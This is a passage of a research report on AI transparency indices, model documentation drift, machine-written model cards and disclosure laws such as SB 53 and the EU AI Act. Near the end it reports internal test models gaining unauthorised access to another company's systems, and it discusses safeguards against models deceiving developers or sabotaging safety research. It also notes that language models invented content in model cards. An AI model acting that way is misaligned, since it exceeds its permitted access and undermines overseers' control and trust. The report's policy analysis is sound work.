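- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024, and named nobody in 2025.
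- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024, and gave no figure in 2025.
- Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had used 16,000 chips of a particular type. In 2025 it gave the type and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips.
- Amazon promised in 2024 to notify customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it had no public versioning protocol for its Nova models.

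These examples are better evidence of growing secrecy than the fall in the average, because they compare answers to the same question and the later answers were worse. But Wan and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they do not show how common such cases were. Some lost points also reflect a change of business strategy. Mistral, for example, lost its point for open weights because its 2025 flagship model was closed.

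The title of Stanford HAI's results announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), accurately describes Meta and OpenAI but not IBM or Writer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding, so a score of 40 or 41 quoted for 2026 is almost certainly the 2025 result. No 2026 edition of the transparency index seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though the 2025 edition came out only on 9 December 2025.

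### What companies leave out

In 2025 only IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs scored above 46, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Those two had the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators. Because their totals were equal, each must have earned six points that the other missed.

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, averaging 15%. They averaged 25% on how people use their models, 26% on computing power, and 29% on impact, which covers who uses the models and in which products. They did much better on acceptable-use policies and on how they release models, with 69% for each.

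Eight of the 13 companies scored zero for data properties, and only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed. Ten companies disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of building their models. No company published detailed usage figures for its flagship model.

Companies published test results more often than the information needed to check them. Twelve published the results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None reported how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model worked out the answers or had already seen them. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model.

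Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies regard details of their computing power as a competitive advantage. Google told them that exact figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets when combined with other details, and might help people reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic's 2025 report repeats one general statement about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 indicators.

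IBM earned all 34 upstream points, so a commercial developer clearly can disclose everything the upstream section asks for. It is much less certain that Google could do so as easily. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and competitors are probably less eager to copy a model of that size than a frontier model.

A company's customers may affect its score as much as secrecy does. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of a model's risks and can demand information before signing a contract, whereas few consumers ask about training data before using a chatbot. Amazon scored only 39 despite being in the business group, and four companies are too few to establish a rule. Still, the pattern is consistent with the British education developers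 who put little effort into transparency because schools did not ask for it.

Companies that openly release a model's weights are not necessarily transparent about how they built it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released theirs, and their transparency scores averaged about 30.

Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford centres behind the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and say the partnerships did not affect the scoring. Readers can at least check IBM's exceptional score, because the project publishes each company's report.

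### Scoring documents automatically

A team of researchers spent a year producing the 2025 index. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used software to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total.

Mamirov and colleagues began by reading the documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They modelled their study on a much larger one from 2024, in which Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, but only about 65% mentioned any safety evaluation, often superficially.

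The software searches the web for public information on each item in a list. Three language models then independently classify the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. The items carry different weights. Safety evaluation and critical risks, such as help with cyberattacks, account for 45% of the marks, and training data for 15%.

The biggest gap was in testing whether models deceive people, an item worth four points per model. The 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points on it, compared with 124 of 200 on hallucinations (confident false statements) and 116 on child safety.

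Mamirov and colleagues give xAI a score of about 80%, although it scored 14 out of 100 in the Stanford index the same month. Different scoring methods partly explain the gap. The Atlas rewards safety reporting and, unlike the Stanford index, has no items for data labour, the number of users or the products that depend on a model. It also gives some credit for vague information, while each Stanford indicator is all or nothing. The gap may also reflect different models, since the Stanford researchers scored Grok 3 and Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documents for Grok 4.1.

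Two problems also make the Atlas harder to trust. Mamirov and colleagues describe a list of 23 items, but their table of weights contains 36, so it is unclear which items the software scored. They also do not report how often the software's scores matched those of human experts.

Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to help search for evidence on six companies and compared its findings with their own. For each company, the agent missed information the researchers had found on an average of eight indicators, but it found additional information on an average of 13. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and it often took an expert to notice. This supports using software to search for evidence while people decide what earns a point, whereas the Atlas uses software for both.

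### Other scales and other subjects

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act. The average is 64%, far above the Stanford figure. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, scored highest, with 38 out of 42. OpenAI's two open-weight models each scored 31 out of 42, or 74%. OpenAI scored only 35 out of 100 in the Stanford index, which assessed its closed model o3. A company's score can therefore depend heavily on which of its models researchers choose.

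The choice of indicators also depends partly on judgement. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) uses five indicators to audit what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about monitoring a model's written reasoning. To choose them, two of the paper's authors rated possible indicators from 1 to 5. They had defined only the two ends of the scale, so the difference between a 2 and a 3 was up to them. The paper advises readers to treat the precise rankings as indicative.

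Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* draws on more than 150 documents to assess how 13 organisations report the effects of their models after release. It covers four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on social impact, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing users' feedback. For each practice, it rates the leading organisations separately from the rest of the field, without numerical scores.

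Between 2025 and 2026, the leaders made "significant" progress on usage information and "moderate" progress on the other three practices. The rest of the field made "limited" progress on incidents and "moderate" progress on research and feedback. Its progress on usage information is "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another, which suggests that the distinction between the two ratings is not very firm.

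According to Partnership on AI, the public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. For example, companies report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other kinds of misuse remains unknown. The finding about usage partly updates the Stanford results, in which usage was among the weakest areas.

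### What a point proves

In most of these schemes, a company earns a point for publishing a statement on a topic, whether or not the statement is true. IBM earned a point for disclosing that its model cost $10 million, and would have earned the same point if the real figure had been $15 million. The study of written reasoning recommends repeating its audit with deeper access, for instance through evaluators who work inside the companies.

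Companies can also learn to write for the scorers. Almost all of IBM's answers in 2025 followed the format of the sample answers that Wan and colleagues had supplied. That made the answers easier to compare, and IBM disclosed facts that no other company did, so the effect was probably good in this case. But Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could concentrate on the heavily weighted items and neglect the others.

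Scores also go out of date. The 2025 index covers the flagship models of May 2025, but by the time it appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and xAI had released Grok 4.1. All 13 companies earned the index's point for keeping a change log, but a log can earn the point and still leave out the entry that a customer needs. Abraham and Bucknall could not find any provider whose public records fully connected its safety tests to the system in use.

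Karanxha and Ofem reviewed 28 methods for assessing transparency, published between 2019 and July 2025, and found that most assess a system only at a single point in time. Nine were mainly checklists, the most common type, and few of these had a graded scale or could run automatically. Only five methods produced an overall index or a weighted score. Six of the 28 involved stakeholders such as clinicians or other experts, usually just once.

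The review is less reliable on how well the methods match legal requirements. It counts 19 studies that refer to a legal or ethical framework, but classifies 24 as aligned with one, 20 partly or informally and four strongly. The safest reading is that many of the methods mention the law, but very few translate particular legal duties into things an assessor can check.

A few methods try to measure more than whether information is present. The Visibility Index Score, one of the 28, rates the quantity, freshness and accuracy of a system's documentation, though it relies on reviewers' judgement. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines forms that vendors fill in when they sell AI to public bodies. Two researchers independently rated the answers from 1 to 3 for how specific, clear and useful they were. A vendor that answered every question with advertising copy would do well on a checklist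 but badly on this scale. The ratings reflect the researchers' opinions of what is useful, though, and a city official deciding whether to buy the system might disagree.

The individual indicators are therefore a better guide than the total score. A lender choosing a model could compare two developers' entries on risk tests and versioning in the Stanford reports. If one developer has disclosed nothing, the lender knows what to ask for before signing a contract. The lender still has to read the answers when both developers have earned the point.

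## What it takes to keep documentation current

The lender should also ask how old those answers are. If the vendor retrains its model every month, someone there has to check the whole document twelve times a year. The continuing view fails in practice if companies can't afford that work or nobody has a reason to do it.

### Why developers struggle with documentation

Writing even a first version can take a lot of work. In an early IBM study, *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019) asked nine developers at the company to write a FactSheet for one of their own models, using a sample with 39 questions. Six later tried again with only ten questions. They preferred the shorter form but still found the task difficult and time-consuming.

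Some developers had forgotten how they transformed their data or which settings they had tried. In one case, recovering the transformations took several hours over two days, even though the original table had only 25 columns and 1,000 rows and the data scientist who had done the work was still available. The answer was in a notebook, a file that combines code with notes and results.

Developers had other problems besides poor recall. Most assumed that bias was not an issue for their model, even when the researchers' further questions showed that it could be. Several worried about revealing proprietary details. They also found it hard to know what to write without knowing who would read it. Financial services teams were an exception because they wrote about 100 pages per model for regulators whose criteria they knew. Hind and colleagues intended developers to write a new FactSheet whenever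 a model changed, so many of these problems would recur with every update.

Practice has improved since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. In the earlier studies, documentation was often missing or depended on one person's initiative. The more recent ones describe standard procedures and dedicated staff, and some employees now have performance targets for good documentation. But companies often leave it unclear who is responsible, and staff struggle to keep documentation current when models change quickly. Some also fear that documentation is becoming a compliance exercise. Most of the studies relied on interviews, in which people may describe their habits more favourably than an observer would.

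The incentives can be especially weak in a small company. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop at an AI start-up, where eight members of the development team discussed 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act. When the team charted each requirement by impact and effort, they put technical documentation in the low-impact, high-effort corner, labelled "Money Pit". Developers thought it had "negligible" value beyond compliance and worried about maintaining it. Seven of the eight agreed that governance competes with product improvements for time and resources. The company already had ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so having a certified management system is evidently not enough to make developers think the documents are worth writing.

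The same team had a much higher opinion of logging, which the Act also requires. Engineers had been relying on customers' incomplete descriptions of errors, but a logging tool let them "trace exactly what happened". This is one start-up, and Jarvers was its AI governance officer. Still, people seem likely to keep up the records they use themselves much more willingly than those they write for an auditor.

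Uncertainty about the rules also discourages people from documenting their systems. When practitioners tried the AI Act documentation templates in *TechOps* (2025), many did not know what the Act required them to document. Some needed help working out what they could record without giving away intellectual property. The start-up had another reason to wait, because the simplified form that the Act promises small companies had still not appeared eighteen months after the Act became law.

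### How documents and code drift apart

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of responsible AI in machine-learning operations, the work of releasing, running and updating models. It uses the term "code–document drift" for documentation that no longer matches the system in use.

Suppose the lender's model card states that the model was trained on loans made between 2021 and 2024, that staff ask for a payslip if an income is missing, and that applicants who score below 600 are refused. In March an engineer changes one line of code so that a missing income counts as zero. In April a colleague retrains the model on newer loans. In May the operations team lowers the threshold to 580. By June all three statements are false because nobody has updated the card.

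Nobody noticed because the software does not depend on the card. If the engineer had broken code that the rest of the program needed, the program would probably have stopped working that afternoon, but a false sentence in a model card causes no error message. The three people also worked in different files, and each may have assumed that one of the others looked after the card. The card can also become wrong when a supplier changes a model that it hosts, even if the lender changes nothing.

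OpenAI's speech-recognition model whisper-large-v3 is a small example. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) found that the associated paper describes 80 channels of audio input, while the model's configuration file specifies 128, probably because the paper came out before this version of the model. A developer who trusted the paper would prepare the audio in the wrong format. They would soon notice that mistake, but Nirujan and colleagues are more concerned about outdated statements on limitations, fairness risks and restrictions on use, which could mislead people for years.

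### Recording facts during the work

One remedy is to ask developers for information while they have it. Nirujan and colleagues describe DocML, a 2023 tool that adds documentation to JupyterLab, where many data scientists write their notebooks. DocML links parts of the documentation to the code and prompts developers to fill them in as they work. With such a tool, the data scientist who deleted 3,000 loan files could have recorded her reason beside the code that deleted them. A colleague who edited that code a year later would know which part of the card to check.

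A prompt can't ensure that her answer is useful, since she might type "cleaning" and carry on. The prompt also covers only work done in notebooks, so it would have missed the threshold change in May.

Other tools collect facts automatically. A training pipeline is a chain of programs that prepares the data, trains the model and tests it. Each program can save metadata about its step, such as which dataset it read, which settings it used and how the model scored. Google's Model Card Toolkit reads these records from a database and puts them into the matching fields of a model card. AIMMX extracts similar information from a finished model's repository, which helps when nobody set up the pipeline to save it.

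Hind and colleagues doubted that companies would accept a single documentation system, because managers, data scientists and compliance officers use different software. They proposed a shared store to which any tool could send facts. The business owner's statement of intended use and the tester's error rates would then be stored together.

Automatic capture still depends on what people choose to save. A review by Nirujan and colleagues summarises a study of 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explaining models. The developers mostly logged training scores, settings and system performance, and rarely fairness or privacy figures. Saving a fairness score takes little more effort than saving an accuracy score, so better tools alone would not have closed this gap. Another study in the review, of 53,925 repositories, found that simple tools for tracking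 experiments were much more common than tools for checking models after deployment. This fits with the start-up's enthusiasm for logging, since developers adopt what helps them right away.

### Inventories and signed records

Captured metadata can also go into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's parts. The lender's would include the model, the datasets and the software libraries, each with its version, supplier and licence. SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used formats for listing software components, now have fields for models and datasets.

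An inventory of a system's components is most useful when something goes wrong with one of them. If a credit bureau announces that one of its files contained thousands of wrong incomes, a lender can search its inventories and find every model trained on that file. However, an inventory doesn't show whether the file was suitable. It is also only as complete as the information suppliers provide, and Chae and colleagues found that the model cards of open-weight models often omit the other models that shaped them.

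An inventory is easy to edit, so a company may want proof that nobody has altered it. A signed record provides this in four steps:

1. The pipeline computes a digital fingerprint of each dataset, script, settings file and set of weights.
2. It combines these into one fingerprint for the whole version.
3. It signs the combined fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed it and whether anything has changed since.
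4. Before release, another program recomputes the fingerprints and blocks the new version if they do not match or if required evidence is missing.

Nirujan and colleagues found versions of all these steps in the research. One system stores the combined fingerprint on a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite, and another blocks a model's release until its evidence meets a set of written rules. Few of the studies tested their tools in long-term real use, so it is unclear how often such checks would block a harmless release or how soon engineers would get impatient and switch them off.

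The final step is the most promising answer to drift because it lets an outdated document block a release, as broken code does. The program could compare the version number on the bias test with the version awaiting release, and stop the release if they differ. But it can't check whether a written explanation is true. If a developer wrongly enters "not applicable" under bias, the signature only proves that the entry hasn't been changed.

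### Updating the template

Even a faithfully completed card can become less useful if its questions are out of date. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, suggest updating templates by looking at what developers write in practice. They downloaded about 1.58 million README files, which serve as model cards on Hugging Face. Of the 2.3 million models there, 753,881 (33%) had no such file. They compared the headings and word counts with the template in NIST's draft standard. A word that is common in the cards but rare in the template might point to a topic the template should cover, though a person would still have to approve each change.

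The results are a good reason to keep that person. The most frequent words in the cards include "information", "needed" and "optional", almost certainly because Hugging Face's standard template puts "More Information Needed" in fields that nobody has filled in. The method could therefore count blank forms as good practice. Bajcsy and Keyrouz also list 28 words from NIST's draft that supposedly appear in none of the 1.58 million files. The list includes "base", "number" and "available", which is hard to believe and suggests a counting error.

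Developers would have more reason to write good documentation if it led to more downloads. In two small samples, model cards that shared more words with NIST's draft belonged to somewhat more popular models, with rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. Among the most popular models there was no relationship (−0.04). Popular models often come from large companies with staff to write the cards, so the positive correlations do not show that a good card attracts users.

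### How well language models write model cards

If developers won't write the cards, a language model could. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this so far, matched 2,541 research papers on models and datasets with the corresponding code repositories and Hugging Face pages. Ten language models then wrote a card from each paper alone, and three others graded a sample of 500 on a scale from 1 to 5.

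The best-performing model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.55 for model cards and 4.30 for dataset cards, but it left out 21% of the fields in the reference model cards and 30% of those in the reference dataset cards. On average, the ten models filled in more than 70% of explicit fields such as model details, but less than half of the fields on ethics and maintenance. GPT-5-Mini scored 4.28 for model cards even though it filled in only 22% of the fields.

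When Zhang and colleagues also gave the best writer the code repository and the Hugging Face page, its results hardly improved. It apparently missed facts in the material it was given.

A weakness of this test is that language models also wrote the reference cards. Two people rated a sample of 100 and scored them clearly higher than unedited drafts. The winning model also helped select the evidence for the reference cards, which may have given it an advantage. Zhang and colleagues advise treating the machine-written cards as drafts for people to review.

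To compare generated model cards with human-written ones, Toma and colleagues chose 48 popular Hugging Face models with long cards, removed the cards, and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and any associated paper. Their tool, MCGenie, required Gemini to cite a source for every fact and to write "Insufficient information" when the files did not contain the answer. A jury of language models found no errors in 26 of the 48 new cards (54%) and one to three wrong sections, out of 34, in each of the other 22.

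About 60% of the errors misreported the cited source, for example by giving the wrong size for a dataset. About 23% were inventions, such as speculation about which data a developer had used. In the remaining 17%, the jury could not confirm the citation, and half of these cases arose because the researchers had removed or shortened some files. The 54% is only a rough figure, because Toma and colleagues did not check the jury's verdicts by hand and Gemini, one of the jurors, was judging its own work.

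Their second tool, MCTidy, had an easier task, and people checked its output. It used an earlier Gemini model to rearrange the same 48 human-written cards under standard headings, with instructions to add nothing. The typical card kept 94% of its information, but the researchers found invented or misinterpreted content in 147 of 1,440 sections (10%). The sections on intended users and ethical considerations had the most problems, with errors in 15 of the 48 cards each. The tool would list "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" as users when the original named only some of them or none. For one DeepSeek model, it added broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original card.

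Toma and colleagues consider these additions vague, easy to correct and of little risk to the documentation. That seems too generous in the DeepSeek case, because a customer who reads that a developer follows certain safety practices will take it as the developer's own statement and may rely on it.

In both studies, models from 2025 did the writing. Current models are much more capable and would probably misreport fewer dataset sizes. But no model can find out why the lender's data scientist deleted 3,000 files if she never told anyone.

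### What software can record and what people must decide

For the lender's model, the work might divide as follows.

| Part of the record | What software can supply | What a person must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Identifiers and dates for the data, code and weights | Whether customers need to know about a change |
| Training data | Size, source and number of deleted files | Why someone deleted them |
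| Settings | The values used in each training run | Why the team preferred them to the alternatives |
| Test results | Error rates for each group, and changes since the last version | Which errors matter most, and what rate is acceptable |
| Intended use | The last approved statement, and a warning if the system has changed since | Which uses are suitable and which are not |
| Known harms | A sorted list of complaints and incidents | Who could be harmed, and how seriously |

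Software can also reduce how much people have to check. If each written answer is linked to the data or code it concerns, the system can prompt someone to confirm the answer only when that data or code changes. Suppose the lender's record has 39 questions and each answer takes ten minutes to check. Checking all of them every month would take 78 hours a year (39 × 10 × 12 / 60). If software handles 25 of the questions and flags an average of three others after each monthly update, staff need only six hours a year (3 × 10 × 12 / 60). These figures are invented and leave out the work of setting up the system, but they suggest that upkeep can be manageable when a company doesn't start again each time.

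A language model could also answer the remaining questions in seconds, but the card would then look complete without anyone having thought about the answers. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets for this reason. MCTidy's results support their concern, because its fabricated content was most common in sections that call for judgement.

Human review of the text is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The jury found about 31 of the 1,632 sections in MCGenie's cards to be wrong, or 1.9%. A reviewer would read around fifty correct sections for every wrong one, and many people would start skimming long before they reached it.

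Machine-written cards do not have to be full of guesses, though. Toma and colleagues' figures for each section add up to 530 blanks in MCGenie's cards and 512 in the human-written ones, so an instruction to mark gaps seems to work fairly well. When they withheld the research papers, the tool left the reason for choosing the training data blank in all 26 cases. Those blanks are useful to a lender because they show what to ask the vendor. For the third of Hugging Face models that have no card, even a half-empty draft with the correct settings would be an improvement.

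Companies could let software draft the factual fields and leave the fields on reasons, uses and harms blank until a named person fills them in. The release check would have to accept "not known". If every field required a full answer, a developer in a hurry would probably use a language model to write one.

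## What disclosure laws require after release, and whether companies comply

A company can switch off its release check, or never build one, unless an outside body requires the records. Legislators in Europe and the United States now require some of this documentation. Their laws differ in how long the duty lasts after release and in whether anyone independent checks the records.

The EU's AI Act covers the widest range of systems, from chatbots to credit scoring. Three American states have narrower laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They apply only to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so they don't cover a lender's credit-scoring model. They are mostly about "catastrophic risk", which the bill text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as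 a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose between candidates. It is the oldest of these laws in operation, and the only one for which researchers have measured compliance at any scale.

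### What companies must publish, keep and update

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep its technical documentation up to date, along with the information it gives to companies building on the model, but the Act sets no deadline for updates. Providers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. Its transparency chapter commits signatories to revise the Model Documentation Form after relevant changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. If a company building on the model needs more information, the signatory normally has 14 days to supply it.

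This is close to the continuing view, and the old versions are kept, as in the hospital's log. But the public sees only the summary of training content. A provider that keeps training its model on new data must revise that summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it significantly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so both must show in another way that their documentation meets the Act.

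Providers of high-risk systems will have to carry out post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing performance data for as long as a system is in use. The vendor of a credit-scoring model, for example, might ask its customers each month for figures on wrongful refusals, following a plan in its technical documentation. This requirement is the clearest legal expression of the view that transparency must continue throughout a system's life, but it is not yet in force. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that legislators postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from most of the rules until their design changes significantly, which gives vendors some reason to launch before the rules apply and put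 off major redesigns.

California's law requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a model. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published on Public.Law, requires the basic report to include only a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. None of these items identifies the snapshot that the developer tested, so a complete report could still leave a customer unable to match the results to the system in use.

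New York and Illinois copied most of this. The table also draws on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate engrossed.

| Law and start date | What the company must publish or keep | What forces an update | How fast | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
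| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026) | Technical file for regulators, information for companies building on the model, public summary of training content | Changes to the model, or further training | No fixed period for the file; six months or less for the summary | The EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (December 2027 or August 2028) | Technical file, monitoring plan and logs | A substantial modification, or problems that monitoring reveals | New assessment before the modified system goes on the market; serious incidents within 15 days at most | The provider or a notified body, then national authorities |
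| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Safety framework, a report for each release, and risk summaries on internal use for the state | A new or "substantially modified" model, or a material change to the framework | Report by the day of release; changed framework within 30 days; incidents within 15 days | The Attorney General, with no routine audit |
| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | As in California, plus a statement of ownership for the state | As in California, plus a change of ownership | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | A new state office and the Attorney General |
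| Illinois, SB 315 (January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028) | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | As in New York, plus the yearly audit | Incidents within 72 hours; audit report within 30 days of receiving it | An independent auditor and the Attorney General |
| New York City, Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | Summary of a bias audit, and a notice to candidates | The last audit is a year old | Notice at least ten business days before use | An independent auditor and a city department |

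It is unclear when the Illinois requirement for release reports takes effect. The bill sets a 2028 start for the framework and audits, as does Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it gives no separate date for release reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* puts those in 2028 too.

None of the laws follows one view throughout. California's release report is a dated document of the kind supporters of certificates want. But the state also expects a yearly review of the framework and, normally, a quarterly summary of the risks from models used internally. The EU's three sets of recipients reflect the audience view. Only Illinois and New York City require a company to hire an outside auditor.

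### Who decides that a model has changed

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. The law does not define the phrase, but a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides what qualifies. One company might count any measurable fall in how often its chatbot refuses questions about biology, while another might count only a large increase in the computing power spent on training. The second company could make its chatbot much more willing to help with dangerous requests without having to publish a new report.

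A large developer must follow its own definition, because breaking its framework is an offence. But it can rewrite the definition and then has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification, so the public might learn of a looser definition weeks after the company first used it. New York and Illinois have the same wording. Their laws, like California's, tie the report to the model rather than the whole system. A developer that removed a safety filter without changing the weights could therefore argue that it had not modified the model, although its framework might separately commit it to keeping the filter. Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger would cover that case.

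In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life. A provider therefore cannot avoid updating the model's documentation by arguing that a change was too small to create a new model, but it still has to judge which changes are relevant enough to record.

The Commission suggests treating a company that modifies another company's model as a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. For a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the limit would be 3 × 10²⁴. This test is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how the modification affects the model. A lender that adapted the model to answer questions about mortgages would fall far below the limit, even if the adaptation had made the model much less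 safe.

Local Law 144 avoids the problem by requiring employers to have an audit less than a year old, whether or not the software has changed. If the vendor retrains the software a month after the audit, the employer can rely on the old result for another eleven months.

### California's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but there is no official evidence yet on whether companies comply. California's first annual reports are due from January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Until then, the best evidence comes from two disputes.

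The first began in February, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. Its framework required safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

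OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording in the model's system card. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes for one. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

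Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the published documents, because the answer depends partly on the company's internal tests and on what it meant when it wrote the framework. SB 53 made the disagreement possible by requiring a public framework that the Midas Project could compare with the release, and it gave the disagreement legal consequences. But the law provides no way to resolve it short of a lawsuit by the Attorney General. Only that office can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, under the penalty section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). That is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be liable.

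The second dispute was over an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models it was testing internally had gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. State officials said that this did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a reportable incident generally involves death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The main exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois, which set a 72-hour reporting deadline, use the same categories, so their laws would probably not have required a report either.

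A month later OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger security and monitoring of models while developers are still training and testing them. That would move the law towards the continuing view, since SB 53's public reports begin only at release. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but added that the protections might be necessary all the same. Whether they are necessary does not depend on OpenAI's motives.

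### Disclosure now, rules later

Long before these disputes, critics had argued that SB 53 trusted companies too much. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed using the law as a national model. Its main objection was that nobody systematically checks whether a company follows its framework. The Attorney General must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion, so the group expected enforcement only in fairly egregious cases.

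The group considers compliance checks insufficient, because a company can write a weak framework and follow it perfectly. It gives the example of a developer that declares it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. SB 53 also does not require a developer to reduce a serious risk it finds in a model already in use. The group wanted any federal agency to have the power to update the rules and act in an emergency, though it accepts that SB 53 is a good first step.

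An earlier version of California's bill included independent audits from 2030, but these were later removed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In the same analysis, the committee calls the bill's approach "very light-touch".

Supporters answer that a government should find out more before it decides what to require. When Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, expanded it in July 2025, he said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was building on a "trust, but verify" approach from a working group convened by the governor. The fullest defence is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November. The argument runs as follows:

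1. AI changes so fast that detailed rules written today may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.
2. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so they should design their own precautions for now.
3. In return, they must disclose those precautions and the evidence behind them, which public bodies can check.
4. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules.

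The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

The reply explains why a legislature might begin with disclosure, but it does not fully answer the objection about checking. Both sides cite the same report by the governor's working group in support, and Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes its warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient". SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies' disclosures than on verifying them. Even Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as unfinished, and want California to become better able to evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have a stake in the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group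 and now works at Anthropic, and another contributor has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

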